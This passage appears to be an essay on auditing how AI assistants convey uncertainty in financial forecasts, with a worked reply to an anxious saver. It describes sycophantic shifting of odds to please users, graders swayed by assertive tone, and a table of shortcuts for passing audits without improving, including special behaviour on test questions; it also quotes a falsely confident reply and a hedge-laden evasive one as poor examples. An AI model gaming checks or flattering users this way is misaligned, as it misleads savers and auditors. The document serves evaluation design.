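A reply can contain the right number and still sound too sure, as in "There's a 65% chance of a gain, so you'll be fine." To check the wording, the auditor first needs the model's own estimate, uninfluenced by the saver's mood. The auditor opens a new conversation, gives the same facts, asks only for the probability, and repeats this about 20 times. Readers then see the original reply with its numbers blanked out and estimate the chance that the words suggest. Their estimates will differ, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats the confidence a sentence conveys as a spread of plausible readings instead of a single value.

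*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting several measures, because each can miss a fault that another reveals. If an assistant's wording always suggests a chance 15 points above its separate estimate, the two are perfectly correlated, so correlation alone would miss the gap. If its wording always suggests 65% while its estimates range evenly from 55% to 75%, the average gap is only 5 points, but the saver can't tell from the wording which forecasts are stronger.

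Zhang and colleagues tested 30 open models on questions with known answers and compared the confidence each model stated with the probability it computed for its answer. The correlation between the two averaged only 0.135. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were worse calibrated than the versions without that training, with an average error of 29 points compared with 19. The computed probabilities are imperfect too, so a mismatch alone does not show which figure is wrong.

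An audit should check how an assistant conveys the certainty of an estimate separately from how it conveys the likelihood of the event. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models sets of 100 simulated risk estimates, for example of a flood. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The models mostly chose middling certainty phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the data showed, even when the researchers supplied the summary figures. The score penalised models for never using the extreme phrases, which may be unfair to a sensibly cautious model. Another way of measuring certainty raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

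An auditor could give the assistant either 10 or 81 years of a fund's returns, with the same average and yearly variation, and ask for a 30-year forecast. If the standard deviation is 18%, the standard error of the average is 5.7 percentage points with 10 years of data and 2 with 81. The assistant should sound noticeably less sure of its forecast when it has seen only 10 years.

### What readers take from a reply

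In the comprehension test, lay readers see a complete reply, then say how likely the fund is to be lower in a year and what they would do now. The replies should come from the paired-prompt test. An assistant might tell both calm and anxious savers that the chance of a loss is 35%, but put the figure after four comforting paragraphs for the anxious ones. Only the readers' answers would reveal a difference in what the two replies convey.

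A second group should see the saver's facts without any reply, because some people would guess a figure near 35% anyway. If readers' estimates have a standard deviation of about 20 points, 100 readers per reply give an average with a standard error of 2 points. The auditor should also report how many readers came within, say, 10 points of the stated figure, because the average can mislead. If half of the readers think the chance is 10% and the other half think it is 60%, the average is 35% even though nearly all of them have misunderstood.

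To judge the second answer, the auditor could tell half of the readers that the saver needs $30,000 next spring and the other half that the saver won't touch the money for twenty years. Each group would also read the assistant's reply to its situation. More of the first group should want to move $30,000 into cash. If both groups choose cash equally often, the replies haven't helped readers connect the odds to the saver's plan.

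AI models can't replace these readers. USC Information Sciences Institute's *When Probably Isn't Enough* reports that people and AI systems often understand words such as "likely" differently. Vanderbilt Health's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026) reports that models readily build on patients' misunderstandings of terms such as "rare". European guidance for drug labels defines "rare" as affecting at most 1 in 1,000 people. Ideally, the readers should have savings, although even then they won't feel what a saver feels during a market fall.

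### What OpenAI's finance benchmark measures

OpenAI published the results of its own test when it launched its personal finance feature in May 2026. More than 50 finance professionals helped evaluate ChatGPT on difficult personal finance tasks. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the feature's default model, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. OpenAI describes the score as a weighted composite of expert-graded response quality and accuracy.

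This is a sensible way to compare models on general usefulness, and involving so many professionals is better than relying on users' ratings. But OpenAI's announcement does not give the weights, the tasks or a separate score for uncertainty, although it says a helpful answer should be clear about uncertainty.

A composite score can hide how well a model handles uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that uncertainty handling made up 10% of the score. One model could reach 79 by averaging 88 on everything else and scoring zero on uncertainty, while another could reach 79 with a perfect score on uncertainty and an average of 77 on the rest. A worried saver would be much safer with the second. The same problem arises with any small weight. The Pro model's lead of 3.5 points could likewise come entirely from better arithmetic or tax knowledge.

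Experts also grade a reply soon after the model writes it. They can tell whether it mentions the main risks and whether its probability is reasonable, but not whether events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time.

Other benchmarks publish more detail. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 finance tasks, each with weighted criteria, and reports "Handling Uncertainty" as its own category. It found that models with similar overall scores could differ considerably on particular skills. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) breaks personal finance down by topic. Among the closed commercial models it tested, accuracy on debt and mortgage questions ranged from 37% to 84%. OpenAI could publish similar breakdowns without releasing its tasks.

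### AI graders and thumbs-up buttons

Expert graders are expensive, so developers often use another AI model to grade answers. Some of these graders penalise expressions of uncertainty, which an audit should reward. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), an AI grader preferred a stronger model's answers to a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added expressions of doubt to the stronger model's answers without changing their content, the figure fell to 22.8%. The grader was a Llama 3 model, and newer ones may do better. But *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that an assertive tone still swayed AI graders, though very little with the best prompt tested.

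The grader's instructions also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading criteria from values such as supportiveness and empathy, which they chose because they were likely to favour flattery. A small model trained on criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played them down. Asking a grader whether a reply is supportive is therefore risky.

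AI graders are more reliable when they answer narrow questions. On the tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026), giving the grader a detailed list of criteria raised the correlation between its grades and those of human experts from 0.20 to 0.63. For most of an audit, the grader only needs to report whether a reply gives a chance of loss, what that chance is and which period it covers, and software can do the rest.

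Even a small error rate in the grader matters when faults are rare. *Jagged Judges* (2026) found that, on items chosen to be difficult, nine leading models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts after trivial changes such as rerunning the question or adding random characters to the instructions. Suppose that 20 replies in 1,000 shift the odds to please the user, and the grader gets 5% of verdicts wrong in each direction. It would flag 19 of those 20 replies and 49 of the other 980, so the assistant would seem to shift the odds more than three times as often as it does. People should check a random sample of the grader's verdicts, including the passes.

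Thumbs-up data can't reflect how a forecast turned out, and a saver who sold in panic and left the service may never click. Approval also depends on who gives it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people chose between answers. In votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 28% of cases and less agreeable in 20%. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, the figures were 16% and 14%. When the stakes were high, the Arena voters' preference for agreeable answers was about twice as strong, but in another dataset the preference weakened.

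Standard sycophancy tests may not reveal the damage done by training on user feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that such training hardly changed models' scores on two of these tests. Thumbs-up data are still useful as a warning about incentives. If users more often approve of replies that state higher chances of a gain, training on their approval would encourage exaggeration.

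### Passing without improving

Once a company has a target, it may find shortcuts to meet it. Training can also produce these shortcuts without the developer intending them. The table lists some for an assistant that gives financial forecasts.

| Shortcut | What it can fool | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The same disclaimer on every answer | Graders who look for caution | Delete the disclaimer and see whether readers' estimates change |
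| Very wide ranges | A count of the outcomes that fall inside | Score the width too, and ask readers what they would do |
| The same odds for every question | Paired prompts | Change the period: the fund's chance of a loss is 46% over one month and 11% over ten years |
| No odds in awkward cases | Calibration | Count the missing forecasts |
| Many easy forecasts | Overall calibration | Report each kind of question separately |
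| Correct odds buried in comfort | Paired prompts and calibration | Ask readers what chance they took from the reply |
| Special behaviour on familiar test questions | Any test | Write new questions and compare with real conversations |

Easy forecasts can hide overconfidence about harder ones. Suppose an assistant gives an 80% chance to each of 100 stock forecasts, of which 60 come true, and to each of 100 near-certainties, such as a fixed loan payment staying the same, which all come true. Overall, 160 of the 200 forecasts come true, exactly 80%, so the assistant looks perfectly calibrated even though it is overconfident about stocks and far too hesitant about near-certainties.

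A disclaimer is the easiest shortcut because the assistant can add one without changing the rest of the reply. An auditor can test for this by asking a question that deserves a firm answer, such as whether insurance covers a $180,000 deposit. If a warning makes readers doubt that the deposit is covered, the auditor should mark the assistant down.

### Who could run an audit, and from what records

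Outside researchers or a consumer group could run the paired prompts and the reader tests with invented savers and an ordinary subscription. They could also collect dated forecasts and wait for the outcomes. They couldn't see the instructions the company gives the model or know for certain when the company changes the model. They would also need test accounts to find out how linked balances affect the replies.

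The developer can see all of this, but it has an interest in passing the audit. OpenAI's early testing group included the marketing professor Daniel McCarthy (Robert H. Smith School of Business, *OpenAI Taps Smith's Daniel McCarthy to Help Evaluate ChatGPT's New Personal Finance*, 2026). Such a group can give useful feedback, but it is not an independent audit. It would be better for an outside auditor to set the questions, the pass marks and the analysis in advance, and for the company to supply the records. A regulator could ask for the same records where it has the power to do so, but whether it has that power over general assistants is often unclear.

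For each forecast, the log should record the date, the model version, the exact event and deadline, the stated probability or range, and the full text of the reply. It should also record the model's inputs, including the user's message, the company's instructions, any notes from memory and any account data. Without these, an auditor who found that the model gave hopeful savers better odds couldn't tell whether the cause was the message, the memory or a difference in their finances. The auditor should add the outcome later, using a source named in advance.

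The records needed for an audit are sensitive, and users may have deleted them before the outcome is known. OpenAI says it deletes synced account data within 30 days after a user disconnects their accounts, and that users can delete conversations and the financial details ChatGPT remembers. This protects users, but an auditor checking a one-year forecast may no longer be able to see the balance it was based on.

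An auditor can check most forecasts without knowing the user's account balance. Whether a broad stock fund rises over the next year does not depend on who asked, so the company can record the event, the probability the assistant gave, the date and the model version without anything that identifies the user. It can test forecasts about personal plans on fictional savers.

A company that replaces its model every few months will withdraw each version before its one-year forecasts can be checked. Unless the company keeps a working copy of each version, an auditor who finds a fault can't learn what caused it or check whether the new model has the same fault.

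## A worked reply to a saver who wants reassurance

Developers need an example of a good reply as well as an audit that can catch misleading ones. In this example, a 58-year-old plans to retire in seven years. Their portfolio of stocks and bonds has fallen 18% to $300,000, and they ask an assistant to tell them it will recover.

### What the assistant can calculate

Suppose that yearly log returns (continuously compounded growth) follow a bell curve, with an average of 4% after inflation and a standard deviation of 11%. Suppose also that returns are independent from year to year and that the saver neither adds nor withdraws money.

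The portfolio loses value over one year if growth is more than 0.36 (4/11) standard deviations below average, which has a 36% chance of happening.

Over seven years, average growth is 7 × 4, or 28 points, and the standard deviation is 11 × √7, or 29.1 points. The median value at retirement is therefore $300,000 × e^0.28, about $397,000 in today's money. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations to either side, from about $273,000 to $576,000.

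The portfolio has a 17% chance of being worth less at retirement than it is now, because zero growth over the seven years is 0.96 standard deviations below average. Before the fall it was worth about $366,000 ($300,000/0.82). Getting back there takes 19.8 points of growth, which is 0.28 standard deviations below average, so the chance of being at or above the old peak at retirement is 61%.

These odds depend heavily on the assumed average return, as the table shows.

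| At retirement, in today's money | Average return of 4% | Average return of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Median value | $397,000 | $345,000 |
| 80% range | $273,000 to $576,000 | $238,000 to $501,000 |
| Chance of being below today's value | 17% | 32% |
| Chance of being at or above the old peak | 61% | 42% |

Both averages are plausible. According to PLANSPONSOR's *What This Year's Capital Market Assumptions Mean to Plan Sponsors*, J.P. Morgan forecasts 6.4% a year for a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, which leaves about 4% after inflation. Investment Officer reports a projection of 3.4% after inflation for the same mix. The *2026 Projection Assumption Guidelines* (Bachand, Cormier and colleagues, 2026), the standard for Canadian financial planners, use assumptions of 6.4% for US stocks, 3.2% for bonds and 2.1% for inflation. A 60:40 mix would then earn about 3% after inflation, and a 1%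 fee would reduce that to 2%.

An assistant could please the saver by assuming an average return of 6%, which raises the estimated chance of regaining the peak to 78%. Bachand and colleagues warn planners against raising a return assumption to "force" a projection that meets the client's goal.

The assistant also has to decide what "come back" means. If returns build up steadily through each year, the portfolio has about an 80% chance of reaching its old peak at some point in the seven years. But it could fall again afterwards, so the 61% chance is more relevant to someone who will live on the money from age 65.

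### Three replies

A falsely confident reply might be:

> You don't need to worry. It will come back. Markets always recover, and seven years is plenty of time. If you stay invested, you'll be fine.

Even with the 4% average, the portfolio has a 39% chance of being below its old peak at retirement. The assistant also can't know that the saver will be fine without knowing what they plan to spend. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, includes a similar case in which the adviser tells a panicking investor "you will definitely recover" and urges them to invest their remaining cash. That reply scores zero for compliance, which under the test's rules makes its accuracy score zero as well.

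A reply buried in hedges might be:

> I'm not a financial adviser, and I'm not sure anyone can answer that. Markets may or may not recover, whatever they've done in the past, and a recovery could take some time. You might want to speak to a professional.

None of this is false, but someone retiring in seven weeks could have received the same answer.

The recommended reply is:

> It's frightening to watch this happen so close to retirement. I can't promise that your portfolio will be back at its old peak or higher when you retire in seven years, but there's about a 6 in 10 chance that it will. There's about an 8 in 10 chance that it will be worth between $270,000 and $580,000 in today's money. These estimates assume returns average 4% a year after inflation and fees. If returns average 2%, a full recovery by then is slightly less likely than not. If you won't need this money before you retire,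 we should check whether you could manage on $270,000. How much will you need from it each year, on top of any pension? I'll work it out with you.

### The reasons for each choice

Earlier findings support most of these choices, but none of the experiments tested this reply or anyone in this saver's position. The last column of the table marks the choices that rest on judgement.

| Choice | Supporting finding | Judgement |
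|---|---|---|
| One sentence about the fear, which doesn't endorse the hope | Models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warm affirmed more false beliefs | That one sentence is enough |
| "More likely than not" | In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, advisers lost approval for "not sure" and "probably", but not for "more likely" | That savers react like people predicting sports results |
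| "6 out of 10 seven-year periods" | Gigerenzer and colleagues found that many people misread what a 30% chance of rain refers to | That people can picture a seven-year period |
| A range with its probability | In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, ranges lowered trust much less than vague statements did | Rounding to the nearest $10,000 |
| Odds for the retirement date, not for next year | None: Beshears and colleagues found that showing long-term instead of one-year returns did not change total investment in stocks | The whole choice, made because the saver needs the money at retirement |
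| No general disclaimer | The standard warning about past performance did not lower the returns investors expected | That naming one assumption does the job better |
| Only one probability and one range | None from money questions | The whole choice |

The assistant names its main assumption partly because users can't otherwise tell a calculated number from an invented one. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a conversation in which a chatbot assigned probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% to four possible equipment faults. It later acknowledged that these were not measured probabilities and called them troubleshooting priorities. Bachand and colleagues require planners to explain their important assumptions to clients. The choice of average return is a judgement, but the calculation shows how much it affects the result.

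The closing question about spending makes the reply fit the saver better. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants thought expert-style advice fitted the person's situation better than AI-style advice, by 0.39 standard deviations. They also thought AI-style advice acknowledged risks more than advice in the style of an online community, so adding more warnings is unlikely to be the best way to improve an assistant's reply. The study doesn't show that asking about spending would close the gap in fit, but the assistant can't test the plan without knowing how much the saver spends.

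### When the saver pushes back

Suppose the saver answers, "Just say yes or no." A bare "yes" would be a promise, and a bare "no" would sound like a forecast that the portfolio won't recover. The assistant could write:

> Neither answer would be true. The chance is about 6 in 10, so it's closer to yes. If you tell me how much you'll need each year, I may be able to give you a yes or no on whether you could retire without a recovery.

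This reply is shorter than the first but gives the same odds. It is encouraging that most people in the sports experiments preferred an approximate chance to a flat prediction, although they had not just demanded a yes or no.

The saver then writes that they haven't slept, that they want to sell everything tonight, and that they will need $9,000 a year on top of their pension. False comfort is a particular danger here, because the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment lost the most accuracy when users expressed sadness. But the assistant now has the figure it needs:

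> I'm sorry, that sounds exhausting. The odds I gave you haven't changed, but your plan doesn't depend on a full recovery. If your $300,000 only keeps up with inflation, you can withdraw $9,000 a year from 65 until you're 98. If you retire with $270,000, the same withdrawals will last until you're 95. A much deeper fall could mean spending less or working longer. You don't have to decide tonight. If you still want less risk tomorrow, we can work out how much to sell. Is there someone you could talk to this evening?

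The assistant can be firm about these ages because they come from division: $270,000 covers 30 years at $9,000 a year. Whether the money will last a lifetime is less certain. Under the Canadian guidelines, a 60-year-old man has a 25% chance of living to 94 and a woman has the same chance of living to 96, so 95 is a reasonable age to plan for, but the saver could live longer.

A harder test uses the worst case on record. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) reports that since 1900, a 60:40 mix has never lost more than half its value after inflation. Half of the old peak is about $183,000, which would last until the saver was 85, so the reply mentions a deeper fall.

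A saver who needed $20,000 a year would run out of money at 80 if the $300,000 only kept up with inflation, and just before 85 even with the median $397,000. The assistant should then say that the plan probably needs to change whether or not the market recovers, and offer to work out the effect of retiring later or spending less.

Suggesting a night's delay is a judgement, but waiting that long usually makes little financial difference. Under the same assumptions, the portfolio typically moves about 0.7%, or $2,000, in a day, although it would move more in a crisis. If the saver seemed at risk of self-harm, the assistant should put the finances aside and help them reach crisis support.

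### A deposit, a single stock and a guaranteed return

The recommended reply would be wrong for some equally anxious savers. If a saver asks whether $180,000 in one ordinary account at an insured US bank is safe, the assistant should answer, "Yes, deposit insurance covers all of it," without giving odds or a range.

Now suppose that the whole $300,000 is in one company's shares. If the standard deviation is 35% a year and the 4% average stays the same, the chance of being at or above the old peak in seven years falls only from 61% to 54%. But the low end of the 80% range drops from $273,000 to $121,000, and the high end rises to $1.3 million. The chance of recovery therefore hides most of the extra danger, and the reply should begin with the low figure. It could say:

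> These shares have roughly an even chance of being back at their peak when you retire. There's a 1-in-10 chance you'd have less than about $120,000. Could you retire on that? If not, you could cut the risk by moving some of the money into a broad fund.

The 4% average is only an assumption for a single company. A real company can also go bankrupt, and the assistant should mention this even though the bell curve used in the calculation never produces a total loss.

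If the saver has put money into a scheme that guarantees 15% a year, the assistant should not estimate a chance of recovery at all, because the calculation assumes that the investment is real. A suitable reply would be:

> I don't think your money is safe there. A guaranteed return that high is a strong sign of fraud. I strongly advise against sending any more, even if they ask for a fee to release your savings. If you tell me the firm's name, I'll help you check whether it's registered.

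Some guarantees are real, such as the interest on an insured deposit, so the assistant should base its warning on the rate and on who backs the guarantee. It should also keep the warning if the saver says a friend has already been paid, since Powdthavee found that some models weakened their fraud warnings after messages like that.

### Whether numbers make people sell

One objection to the recommended reply is that a frightened saver may read "6 out of 10", think about the other four and sell. Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues (2021) show in *When Do Investors Freak Out?* that selling in a panic could be costly. They examined 298,556 US households with brokerage accounts from 2003 to 2015, and counted a panic sale when a household's portfolio fell by at least 90% in a month and sales accounted for at least half of the original value.

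Only about 0.1% of households made a panic sale in an ordinary month, and up to three times as many did in a crisis, but 9% made at least one over the 13 years. Investors over 45 were more likely than others to panic during sharp market falls. Of the investors who panicked, 30.9% had not returned to risky assets by the end of 2015. The true share may be higher, because the sample included only households that still had an open account.

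Selling did protect investors when markets were falling fast, so an assistant that hid the odds to prevent every sale would also discourage some sensible sales.

The study did not test whether hearing odds causes people to sell. People in the experiment by Beshears and colleagues put more into stocks after seeing charts of past returns, but they had not recently seen their savings fall. Nobody has shown how frightened savers react to a reply like the recommended one.

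Promising savers that the market will come back is also risky. With a 36% chance of a loss over the next year, more than a third of savers who hear that promise would be worse off a year later. They would then have a good reason to distrust the assistant, perhaps just when it was advising them not to sell. Savers who had heard the range would at least know that a further fall was possible. Giving the odds therefore seems better, but a developer should test this by recording what savers do after each kind of reply.

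### Savers who would rather not know

Some savers may not want the odds at all. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) found that investors logged in 9.5% less after market falls. Those who tended to avoid checking their accounts also traded less in falling markets, which may have protected them from overreacting.

People also avoid bad news they already know. Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Utility*, told investors how their largest holding had performed, then offered to pay them to answer questions about it. Investors were 20.8% more likely to take part if the holding had gained than if it had lost. Being reminded of a loss can therefore be unpleasant in itself, so the recommended reply doesn't repeat that the portfolio is down 18%. That choice is a judgement, since the study did not involve AI assistants.

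*Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of more than 560,000 people and estimated that 30% avoided medical information or were likely to. People who felt overloaded with information were more likely to avoid it (a correlation of 0.26). This gives some support to offering only one probability and one range, although a correlation can't show that shorter answers would reduce avoidance.

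Avoidance was also more common for Huntington's disease (40%), which is incurable, than for diabetes (24%), which people can manage. The estimates are too imprecise for the difference to be strong evidence, but it is a reason to suggest something a saver can do when telling them the odds.

An assistant can respect a wish not to know without making a false promise. If the saver writes "no numbers, please", the assistant can offer to check the plan and leave out the odds of a recovery. This doesn't apply when not knowing would lead to a bad decision. If a saver needs $30,000 from a stock fund next spring, the assistant has to say that the money is at risk, even if it gives no percentage.

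A saver who asks to be told that the market will come back is asking for a forecast, not asking to be kept from knowing. Promising that it will would give them a false belief to plan around.

### What a calm tone implies

A calm reply can suggest that there is little to fear, even if its numbers are all right. Impersonal wording may add to this effect. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) found the impersonal form more credible, so "there is a 6-in-10 chance" could sound like an established fact when it depends on an assumed return of 4%. Stating the assumption is better than adding "I'm not sure", because the saver can then ask what happens if the assumption is wrong.

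The assistant can't fully answer this objection, because every reply has a tone and an alarmed one would also imply a claim. But it can make sure it sounds only as calm as the plan justifies. The saver who needs $9,000 a year has some reason to feel calmer after the second follow-up, but the one who needs $20,000 does not. If both received equally soothing replies, the tone would mislead the second saver even though the odds were the same. The assistant can still be kind to that saver, but it should state the shortfall in its first few sentences.
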